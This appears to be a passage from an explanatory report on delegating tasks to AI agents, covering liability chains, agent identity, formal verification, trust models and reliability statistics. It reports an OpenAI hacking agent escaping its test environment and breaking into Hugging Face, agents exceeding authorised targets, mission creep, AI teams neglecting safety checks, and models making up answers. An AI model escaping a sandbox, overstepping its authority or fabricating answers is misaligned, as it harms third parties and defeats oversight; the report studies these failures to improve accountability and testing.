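The other breach, the July incident that DeBardeleben discusses, began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had made an agent less likely to refuse hacking tasks and set it to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. The agent was supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but it got out and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took over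 several days, none of them individually directed by a person.

Hugging Face reported the incident first. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI then published an official report on the failures, which Washenko (2026) covered on 26 August in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. Publishing such a report helps other firms avoid the same mistakes, but on its own it is transparency rather than accountability in Bovens's sense.

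Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had delegated anything to the agent. Like the cyclist, they had no contract covering the task and no chance to examine the evidence beforehand. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but Services Australia depended on the company whose agent caused the breach to find and report it.

### When one agent delegates to another

OpenAI was the only company delegating in both cases. A grocery order could soon pass through several companies. The customer asks a personal agent for dinner, the personal agent places the order with the shop's agent, and the shop's agent hires a delivery company's agent, which dispatches a vehicle. If one agent passes on "nut-free cake" as "a cake", the customer may receive a cake containing almonds, and the four companies may blame one another.

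Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents in such a chain will pass requests along without thinking, as long as nothing triggers a safety filter. They propose that each party in the chain should be responsible for the whole task it accepted, including any part it delegated. The customer would complain to the personal agent's provider, which would claim from the shop, which would claim from the delivery company. Builders already work this way. If the wiring is faulty, the homeowner calls the builder, and the builder deals with the electrician.

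The arrangement spares the customer from investigating companies they have never heard of. However, how well it works depends on the underlying contracts. If a ruined order costs £60 and the delivery company's contract limits its compensation to £20, the shop bears the other £40 even if the delivery company caused the whole loss. If the personal agent's provider has gone bankrupt, the customer may recover nothing. The cyclist has no contract with anyone in the chain, so the proposal doesn't help them, and they still depend on the general law.

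Tomašev and colleagues also describe the agents themselves as accountable. An agent can check another agent's work, but today it cannot own money or appear in court, so the proposal works only if a person or company answers for every link in the delegation chain.

Long chains also take the task further from the person who started it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. A personal agent's provider might accept liability for a £60 grocery order but have its agent stop and ask before ordering £5,000 of catering. Signed payment permissions can also cap the loss. If the customer authorises only £60, an agent further along cannot spend £600, but the cap does not address problems other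 than overspending, such as the almonds.

All of this requires a log that shows who delegated what to whom, and with which limits, and that nobody can secretly rewrite. In the proposal, the shop's agent checks the delivery and signs a statement about the result, and the personal agent checks both the shop's own work and that statement. The log would then show at which step the "nut-free" requirement was lost.

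The records must also identify the agents, which is harder than identifying people. Anyone can copy an agent thousands of times, or replace the model inside it while keeping its name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, by Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), proposes an identity record with four parts:

- A fingerprint of the model, which is a code that changes if someone alters the model's files.
- A profile of how the agent normally behaves, so that others can notice if someone has secretly swapped the model.
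- A cryptographic key, with which the agent signs its messages.
- A record of delegation, which ties the agent's actions to a responsible human and sets a time limit on its authority.

With such a record, the delivery company could not easily test one model, then deploy a cheaper one and pass it off as the original. An owner also could not easily deny having authorised the agent. Ramil and colleagues prove some of these protections mathematically, assuming standard cryptography is secure.

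A signature shows whose key approved an action, but not whether that person understood it or could have stopped it. A company could name one junior employee as the responsible human for ten thousand agents, making that employee a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. It would be safer to also name the company and someone senior enough to shut the agents down. Somebody also has to read the logs. OpenAI had kept logs of the runs in which its agent broke into the Medicare portal, but took almost two months to find the breach.

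## What has to be verified before a task is delegated?

Verification means gathering evidence or proof that the delivery vehicle can and will perform the task within its limits. The shop needs to do this before the trip, because a log can show who sent the vehicle out and on whose authority, but people read it only afterwards. It has to start from a written statement of the task, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the vehicle's behaviour with.

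### A claim that someone can test

Suppose the manufacturer tells the shop that the vehicle "works". No test could confirm or refute this. If the vehicle gets stuck in snow, the manufacturer can reply that it works in normal weather. Suppose instead the manufacturer says that the vehicle delivers up to 5 kg to any address in these twelve streets between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., except in snow. A tester can then pick an address, an hour and a load, and see whether the bag arrives.

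*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) treats precise, consistent and complete requirements as a precondition for verifying anything. The table shows what those requirements might look like for the grocery delivery.

| Part of the task statement | For the delivery vehicle | One way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | The right bag, undamaged, at the right door within 40 minutes | Send test orders and inspect the bags |
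| Operating conditions | Up to 5 kg, these twelve streets, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., no snow | Test at the edges, such as a full load on the steepest street at dusk |
| Forbidden side effects | Never leave the permitted paths or pass within half a metre of a pedestrian | Stage encounters on a closed track and measure the distances |
| When to stop or ask | Stop and call an operator if the path is blocked or the position is uncertain | Block the path, then cover a sensor |

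Writing down the requirements can reveal a problem before any test. For example, a delivery vehicle may be required to reach the customer by six and to stay within a speed limit of 4 miles an hour. If the order leaves the shop at ten to six and the customer lives a mile away, the vehicle would have to average at least 6 miles an hour, so it can't meet both requirements.

The list of forbidden side effects is the hardest part to complete. People take many limits for granted, as with Baier's babysitter, and Leahy and colleagues note that "reasonable" behaviour is hard to turn into requirements for a machine. Testers should therefore also watch ordinary trips for harms that nobody thought to list.

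The rule for when to stop must be verified separately. Software can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but as Leahy and colleagues note, this does not settle whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid some roads or stop altogether. The vehicle must also detect when something has gone wrong, so testers should check how many of its own errors it detects.

Some requirements are impossible to test directly before deployment. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. One vehicle would need 114 years of continuous driving to reach a million hours, and it would be on the road unverified the whole time. Engineers instead work out what each part must achieve, such as how often a camera may miss a person and how fast the brakes must respond. They then have to show that meeting these smaller requirements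 is enough to meet the original one. If fog can blind both the main camera and its backup, multiplying their separate failure rates makes the vehicle look much safer than it is.

### Actual trust

A vehicle that has passed all these tests may still be unable to make tonight's delivery. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah therefore propose a further check, just before the task, for what they call "actual trust". A trustor has actual trust only if it can verify that the trustee is able and committed to carry out the task. Actual trust is closer to knowledge than to a decision to leave the vehicle alone. A customer who orders without checking anything delegates the task without actual trust.

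One model of trust has three layers. The first is ability, meaning the trustee has some sequence of actions that would ensure the result. The trustee can be a group. For example, two vehicles that hold 3 kg each may be able to deliver a 5 kg order together, though neither could alone. The second layer adds the trustor's knowledge of those abilities, and the third adds the trustee's commitment to the task. The model uses publicly announced commitments because giving everyone full access to a system's intentions would conflict with privacy and good software design.

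Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah write this in Event-B, a method in which engineers describe a system's possible states and the events that change them. They start with a rough description and add detail in steps, while software tries to prove that no event breaks the rules. In their model, one event records that a trustor trusts a group with a task. It can happen only if:

- The model lists the group as able to deliver the task.
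- The trustor knows the abilities of every member of the group.
- The group has committed to delivering the task for this trustor.
- The group has at least one member, and the trustor is not in it.

A vehicle with a flat battery fails the first condition, even if it has made 500 successful trips. A charged and available vehicle fails the second if the customer knows nothing about it. A charged vehicle that the shop has promised to another customer fails the third.

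The proof software automatically confirmed that recording trust in this way never breaks two rules: nobody trusts themselves with a task, and every trustor always has somebody to trust with every task. The second rule is more a design goal than a fact about deliveries. When every vehicle is charging, nobody meets the conditions, and a real system would have to tell the customer so.

These proofs show that the records are consistent, but not that they are true. The model takes the vehicle's ability as an input instead of calculating it from the charge and the distance. If the battery gauge shows 80% when the real charge is 8%, the model will allow a trip that the vehicle can't finish. The published model also has an event for adding trust but none for withdrawing it when a battery runs down on the way. It accounts for side effects only if somebody has written them into the task.

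The model also has no degrees of ability or commitment, so it can't distinguish a vehicle that abandons a third of the jobs it accepts from one that abandons none. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, developed a logic that expresses beliefs about competence and willingness as probabilities. A customer could then require at least a 90% chance that the vehicle will act in a way that completes the delivery. No program can check every statement in this logic, because beliefs depend on an ever-growing history, but Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions that a computer can check.

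Degrees matter because no real vehicle can guarantee a delivery. A tree may fall across the path, or a wheel may come off. The shop therefore needs a track record of how often charged vehicles complete such trips, and a check before departure that this vehicle is in the condition the record covers.

### What a proof can show

A thousand test trips may miss a program error that appears only in a rare combination of circumstances. Formal verification avoids this by mathematically checking every case in a description of the system, but its value depends on which part of the system the description covers. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. To follow it, the vehicle has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop, and then stop.

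Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify the deciding. Their method suits systems in which a separate program makes the high-level choices from explicit beliefs and goals. A belief here is just the information that the program acts on, such as "no car is coming". They replace a requirement about the world with one about beliefs:

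$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Box\,B_{\text{vehicle}}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The left side means that nothing bad ever happens, and the right side means that the vehicle never believes something bad is happening. The aim is to show that the vehicle never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

Model checking uses software to prove properties of a program by exploring every possible run of the program or of a model of it. If a vehicle's program receives three yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a car is coming, whether the path is clear and whether the charge is sufficient, there are eight combinations at each step. The checker tries them all, however unlikely, so it needs no description of the street. This could prove that the vehicle never starts to cross a road while its inputs indicate that a car is coming.

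But if the camera misses a grey car in the rain, the vehicle can pull out in front of it without breaking any of its proven decision rules. Dennis and colleagues say their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. They want the remaining assumptions to be explicit, which is useful because if a vehicle with proven decision rules hits a car, investigators have good reason to check the camera and brakes first.

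It is much harder to prove anything about perception that a system has learned from examples. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a child, so there is no complete requirement to prove. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving the main decisions to components with explicit rules and checking opaque components while they run. For example, a monitor could stop the vehicle whenever its camera and laser sensor disagree, though this would not help if both missed the child.

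Many software agents have no separate rulebook for their decisions because a language model chooses each step, so the method Dennis and colleagues use can't prove much about those choices. Engineers can still verify simpler software around the model, for instance to show that no payment above £60 leaves the account without the user's approval.

Open environments add another problem, because a proof about a model of a street covers only what the model includes. If the model contains no horses, the proof can't show how the vehicle behaves near one. Leahy and colleagues want systems to detect when their model no longer fits the environment and warn their users. A more ambitious system might rerun its own tests after a change, but somebody would then have to verify the component that runs them.

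In a report with colleagues, Michael Fisher argues that robots in critical roles need strong verification that goes beyond estimates of probability. This demand is realistic for decision rules, but for cameras in busy streets, most of the evidence still comes from counting failures in tests.

### Why ability is hard to compute

Checking what a program does is easier than checking what a system is able to do. Ability means that there is some strategy, a plan of what to do in each situation, that succeeds whatever everybody else does. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, give the example of an autonomous taxi:

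$$\langle\langle \text{taxi} \rangle\rangle\, G\, \neg\text{fatality}$$

The formula means that the taxi can drive in a way that never gets anybody killed. To check it, a computer has to search the possible strategies for one that achieves this. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe the taxi's situation, which gives about a million possible situations. If the taxi can take either of two actions in each, the number of strategies has more than 300,000 digits. Clever methods avoid trying them one by one, but the problem remains hard.

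Incomplete information makes verification even harder. Suppose one of two footbridges is closed and the delivery vehicle has enough charge to try only one. A working route exists, but the vehicle can't guarantee the delivery because it has no information about which bridge is open. The computer therefore has to find one strategy that works in every situation the vehicle can't distinguish from the others.

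For agents that act only on their current situation, nobody knows a method that is fast in general. For agents that remember everything, the problem at best provably takes exponential time and at worst is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Mikulski and colleagues make some cases manageable by checking each agent separately against a simplified description of the others. For example, engineers could verify the vehicle assuming that crossing traffic has a red light when the vehicle's light is green, and then verify the traffic lights.

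The shop can often check whether the software already installed in the vehicle will deliver the groceries, which is easier than checking whether some ideal software could. The strategy is then fixed, so there is no need to search for one, although the number of situations to check may still be huge. What the installed software will do is also what matters to the customer, who won't get the groceries if the vehicle could have crossed one bridge but always tries the other.

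### The model, its tools and its partners

The same AI model can perform very differently when tested with different software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

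ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. At medium reasoning effort, the gap was wider, with scores of 38.6% and 98.4%.

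An earlier OpenAI model showed the same effect. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The right score to use depends on how the deployer will run the model. The adapted setup is legitimate, and its result is more relevant to a company that will use the same settings. A company whose own software discards the model's reasoning after each request should not expect a score of 100%. The design of the surrounding system can also greatly improve a smaller model's performance. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on limited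 hardware, with agents that wrote confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder attributes to many design choices working together.

The other agents a system works with matter too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

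No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost target. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else went home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, which is over the target. The builders therefore had to favour one goal, and the finished program showed which one they chose.

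Teams generally favoured safety less than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on a different task, would not have predicted how a team would behave.

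Srinivasan and colleagues found that much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harm when they found one. Statistically, 84% of the gap was accounted for by whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and give one agent the authority to change any part of the program.

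All the models came from Anthropic, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller in routine work. But the study is still a good reason to verify the whole arrangement. If an ordering agent, a route planner and a vehicle will handle the groceries together, the shop should test them together, with the tools and permissions they will have in use. It should also repeat the relevant tests when one of them changes, because an overnight software update can leave the vehicle running software that the shop hasn't tested.

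### Doing only what was asked

An AI system may succeed by going beyond its task, just as a vehicle that always arrives on time may be cutting through gardens. Tests of ability can easily miss this because they score the result. To find out whether a system stays within its task, testers need situations in which going beyond it would help the system succeed.

After its agent broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

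The improvement is large, but it applies to one version of the model and one kind of temptation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. This is a reviewer's impression rather than a measurement. Still, a deployer should not assume that a new version is as restrained as the old one, even if it scores higher on every test of ability.

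A more capable model could make overstepping worse. If a personal agent gets a cheap train ticket by cancelling the user's existing booking without asking, the deployer could remove the agent's permission to cancel bookings, then test whether it looks for another way to cancel them.

### An eye test that works without a doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), which screens people with diabetes for eye disease. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

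The authorised task is narrow. The software detects "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and recommends that the patient either see a specialist or come back in 12 months. The FDA authorised it for use with one specified camera, in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Pregnant patients and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss should not use it. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. It doesn't check for other eye diseases, so a patient with a negative result could still have glaucoma.

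In the main trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and locked the software before the trial began. Staff with no experience of photographing retinas took the pictures after a few hours of training. Experts at a separate reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes without relying on the software's answer. The trial therefore tested the software together with the camera and the kind of staff who would use it.

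Abràmoff and colleagues had decided in advance that the system should detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. Setting thresholds beforehand matters because a company that sees its results first can choose a standard those results meet. Among the 819 people with usable results, the system detected 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, Abràmoff and colleagues put the rates at 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceed the thresholds, although the margin of error for the first extends down to 81.8%, below the 85% threshold.

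The system still missed 25 people with the disease. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what care patients would otherwise get. A patient who would otherwise see a specialist every year has less to gain from the system than one who would not get an eye examination at all.

The developer accepted liability for the system's errors when doctors use it as authorised. This makes it easier for a surgery to adopt the system, because the surgery's doctors don't interpret the images and could not easily catch a mistake. In 2019, the American Medical Association took the position that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept such liability. Accepting liability gives the developer a reason to be careful, but the evidence that the system can detect the disease comes from the trial.

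*The SEE Study* (Wolf et al., 2021) tested IDx-DR on 310 children and young people with diabetes, who were younger than the patients the FDA had authorised it for. It correctly cleared about 79% of those without diabetic retinopathy, compared with about 90% of the adults without it in the original trial, so a larger share of young patients without it would have been sent to a specialist unnecessarily.

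## How much evidence shows that a system can do the task?

The trial of the eye-screening software produced 819 usable results, which was enough to estimate how often the software was right. The number of results a tester needs depends on how rare failures must be. A shop could gather enough evidence for ordinary dinner deliveries in a day, but showing that a driverless car rarely kills anyone takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

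### Three hundred clean deliveries

Suppose the delivery vehicle makes 300 trips without a failure. It might never fail, or it might fail once in 500 trips and have been lucky so far. To work out which failure rates the record rules out, assume that the vehicle fails with probability $p$ on each trip, independently of the other trips. The chance of $n$ clean trips in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually reject a failure rate if it would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

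$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean deliveries, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails on fewer than 1% of trips. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean deliveries, or more than four years at 20 a day. The 95% is not the probability that the vehicle is this good, because that also depends on what the shop knew beforehand.

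The length of the track record a system needs depends on the success rate the customer requires before delegating. For an ordinary dinner, the customer required a success rate above 85%, and 19 trips without a failure are enough to show that. When the bag contained medicine, the threshold rose to about 98.1%, which takes 154 trips without a failure to show.

One failure in 300 trips raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the shop would need 474 trips with just that one failure to get back to 1%. A manufacturer can't avoid this by restarting the count after each failure and reporting only the final clean run. When many firms run the same test, some may also pass by luck. If 20 manufacturers each tested a vehicle that fails on 1% of trips, about one of them would complete 300 trips without a failure.

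### Driverless cars and rare deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

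Ten years later, Waymo's fleet has almost covered that distance. The company, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But at the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, ordinary traffic would have had only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show an improvement. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category.

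Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. The table compares Waymo's figures for crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
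| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures for serious injuries imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to luck, even though 3 is a very small number.

Waymo has a stake in these results, although it publishes the data so others can check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. People leave about half of their crashes unreported, so to make the comparison, the researchers had to read descriptions of crashes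 and judge which ones a person would have reported.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though Waymo had driven relatively few miles there. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it covered. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out motorways, and its cities get little snow. The record is therefore strong evidence about Waymo's cars on those streets, weaker evidence about how they would drive in a Minnesota winter, and almost no evidence about a grocery robot on a pavement in Cambourne.

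Other driverless fleets are harder to judge because American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but outsiders can't tell from those counts which fleet was safer per mile.

Simulations can provide some evidence about deaths before a fleet has driven enough miles to measure them directly. Waymo used police reports to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that people caused, so they can't reveal crashes that the software might cause but no human driver would.

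### What an average leaves out

If a delivery vehicle succeeds on 90% of its trips and each trip is independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. A customer who orders twice a week would therefore have a less than even chance of going four weeks without a failed delivery.

Two vehicles with the same 90% average can also differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose one fails at random, while the other always fails at the one address in ten that has a steep drive. Nobody can plan around the first vehicle's failures. The second delivers all eight dinners to nine customers in ten, and the shop can send a courier to the tenth.

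Researchers measure an AI agent's consistency by giving it each task several times and counting the tasks it completes every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces this measure to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer service requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% eight times out of eight. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, that second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which a shop would want to know before choosing which requests to give it.

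Newer models can still be erratic. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gave agents multi-stage analytical tasks, with three attempts at each. In a category labelled "go", GLM-5.3-Flash made all the right decisions at least once on 54% of the tasks, but did so in all three attempts on only 31%. The 18 tasks labelled "divert" were much harder. Eleven of the 13 agents got none of them right in all three attempts, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, got two right.

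Success on at least one attempt is the right measure when someone can compare the attempts and keep the best. A programmer might ask an agent for three versions of a function and use the one that works. But someone who wants dinner delivered or an email sent to a client usually gets only one attempt.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues go well beyond repeated success. They turned their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

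| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
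| | Environment | How much accuracy survives harmless changes, such as a new date format |
| | Wording | How much accuracy survives a reworded instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether jobs with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the actual results, combining the two measures above |
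| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | How mild the harm is when it does break one |

The outcome measure is the same consistency score as for the delivery vehicle. It comes from the variance of the results, which is $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ for a success rate of $\hat{p}$ and can't be larger than 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

$$1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{0.25} = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

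A success rate of 0.9 has a variance of 0.09 and so scores $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, while a rate of 0.5 has the maximum variance and scores 0. The first public version of the paper used an incorrect formula, and four readers spotted the mistake. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all agree, so a system that succeeded nine times in ten got the same score as one that succeeded half the time.

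The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. Rabanser and colleagues also used 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 that contained errors such as wrong answers in the key. They also made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and reworded each instruction in five ways.

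Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the models, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. A reliability score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent works 87% of the time. Because the two scales differ, comparing rankings is more informative. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability, while the agent that ranked first had an accuracy of 74.6%. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

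Most agents coped well with failing tools but could fail when a request was worded differently. For example, some agents could handle only one of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", though both mean the same thing. On the airline tasks, agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) raised the share of tool calls that failed or stalled from none to 60%. The agents still completed almost as many tasks at least once in three attempts, but far fewer in all three. At the 60% rate, Claude Opus 4.6, which held up best, completed only 56.5% of the tasks in all three attempts. An agent can therefore seem unaffected by faults if testers check only whether it succeeds at least once.

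Rabanser and colleagues added models released after January 2026 to the final version of their paper. The new models were clearly more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The overall scores depend on some debatable choices. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, objected that weighting everything equally doesn't suit every use. A bank, for example, cares much more about harmful errors than about varying costs. The reviewer also pointed out that the confidence figures come from asking each model how sure it is, and another AI model judges the harm. If several measures rise and fall together, the total counts the same quality more than once. Predictability, at least, seems to overlap with accuracy. In the tracker's table, the four most accurate agents score 0.80 or more for predictability, and the three least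 accurate score below 0.60.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

They also answer the objection that agents will become reliable as models improve, without separate work on reliability. A perfectly accurate agent is perfectly consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for narrow tasks at which models nearly always succeed. Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% raises the chance of eight successes in a row from 43% to 92%, even if nobody works on consistency. Somebody still has to show that the rate is 99% for the task at hand, and testing an agent with one fixed wording does not show how accurate it is with other wordings.

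### Does the system detect its own failures?

Fisher and colleagues compare two positioning systems. The less accurate one left the vehicle with an undetected false position 0.25% of the time, compared with 1% for the more accurate one, because it detected most of its own errors. Michael Milford, the roboticist who led the working group behind the example, adds that the less accurate system is far more useful to many potential users, but researchers are much more likely to get the more accurate one into a leading journal or conference.

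False alarms could offset the less accurate system's advantage. Suppose it also raises an alarm in 5% of the cases where its position is correct. False alarms would then occur in 4.75% of all cases, the same share as correctly detected errors. The vehicle would stop almost one time in ten, and half of the stops would be unnecessary. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong may start ignoring the alarms.

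Showing that a system detects its own errors also takes a lot of testing, because only the errors count as trials. In 1,000 tests, a system that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 errors. If it detects all 50, the $3/n$ rule shows only that it misses fewer than 6% of its errors.

AI agents are not yet good at predicting which tasks they will fail. In the tracker's table, the most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. Given one task it had completed and one it had failed, it was more confident about the completed one only 54% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but are often no better at predicting which tasks they will fail. A vehicle that reports 90% confidence before every trip may be right on average, but its reports don't help the customer decide which evening to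 order from somewhere else.

Factual questions allow a simpler test, because a model that doesn't know the answer can decline to give one. In AA-Omniscience, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it guessed, which it calls the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

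A model that guesses more often when it lacks the answer doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers overall. A model that can answer 95% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong about 3% of the time, while one that can answer half correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong about 5.5% of the time. But when the first model lacks the answer, it is more likely to make one up than to decline to answer, which matters most for users who ask about obscure subjects.

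### A rising average and a single job

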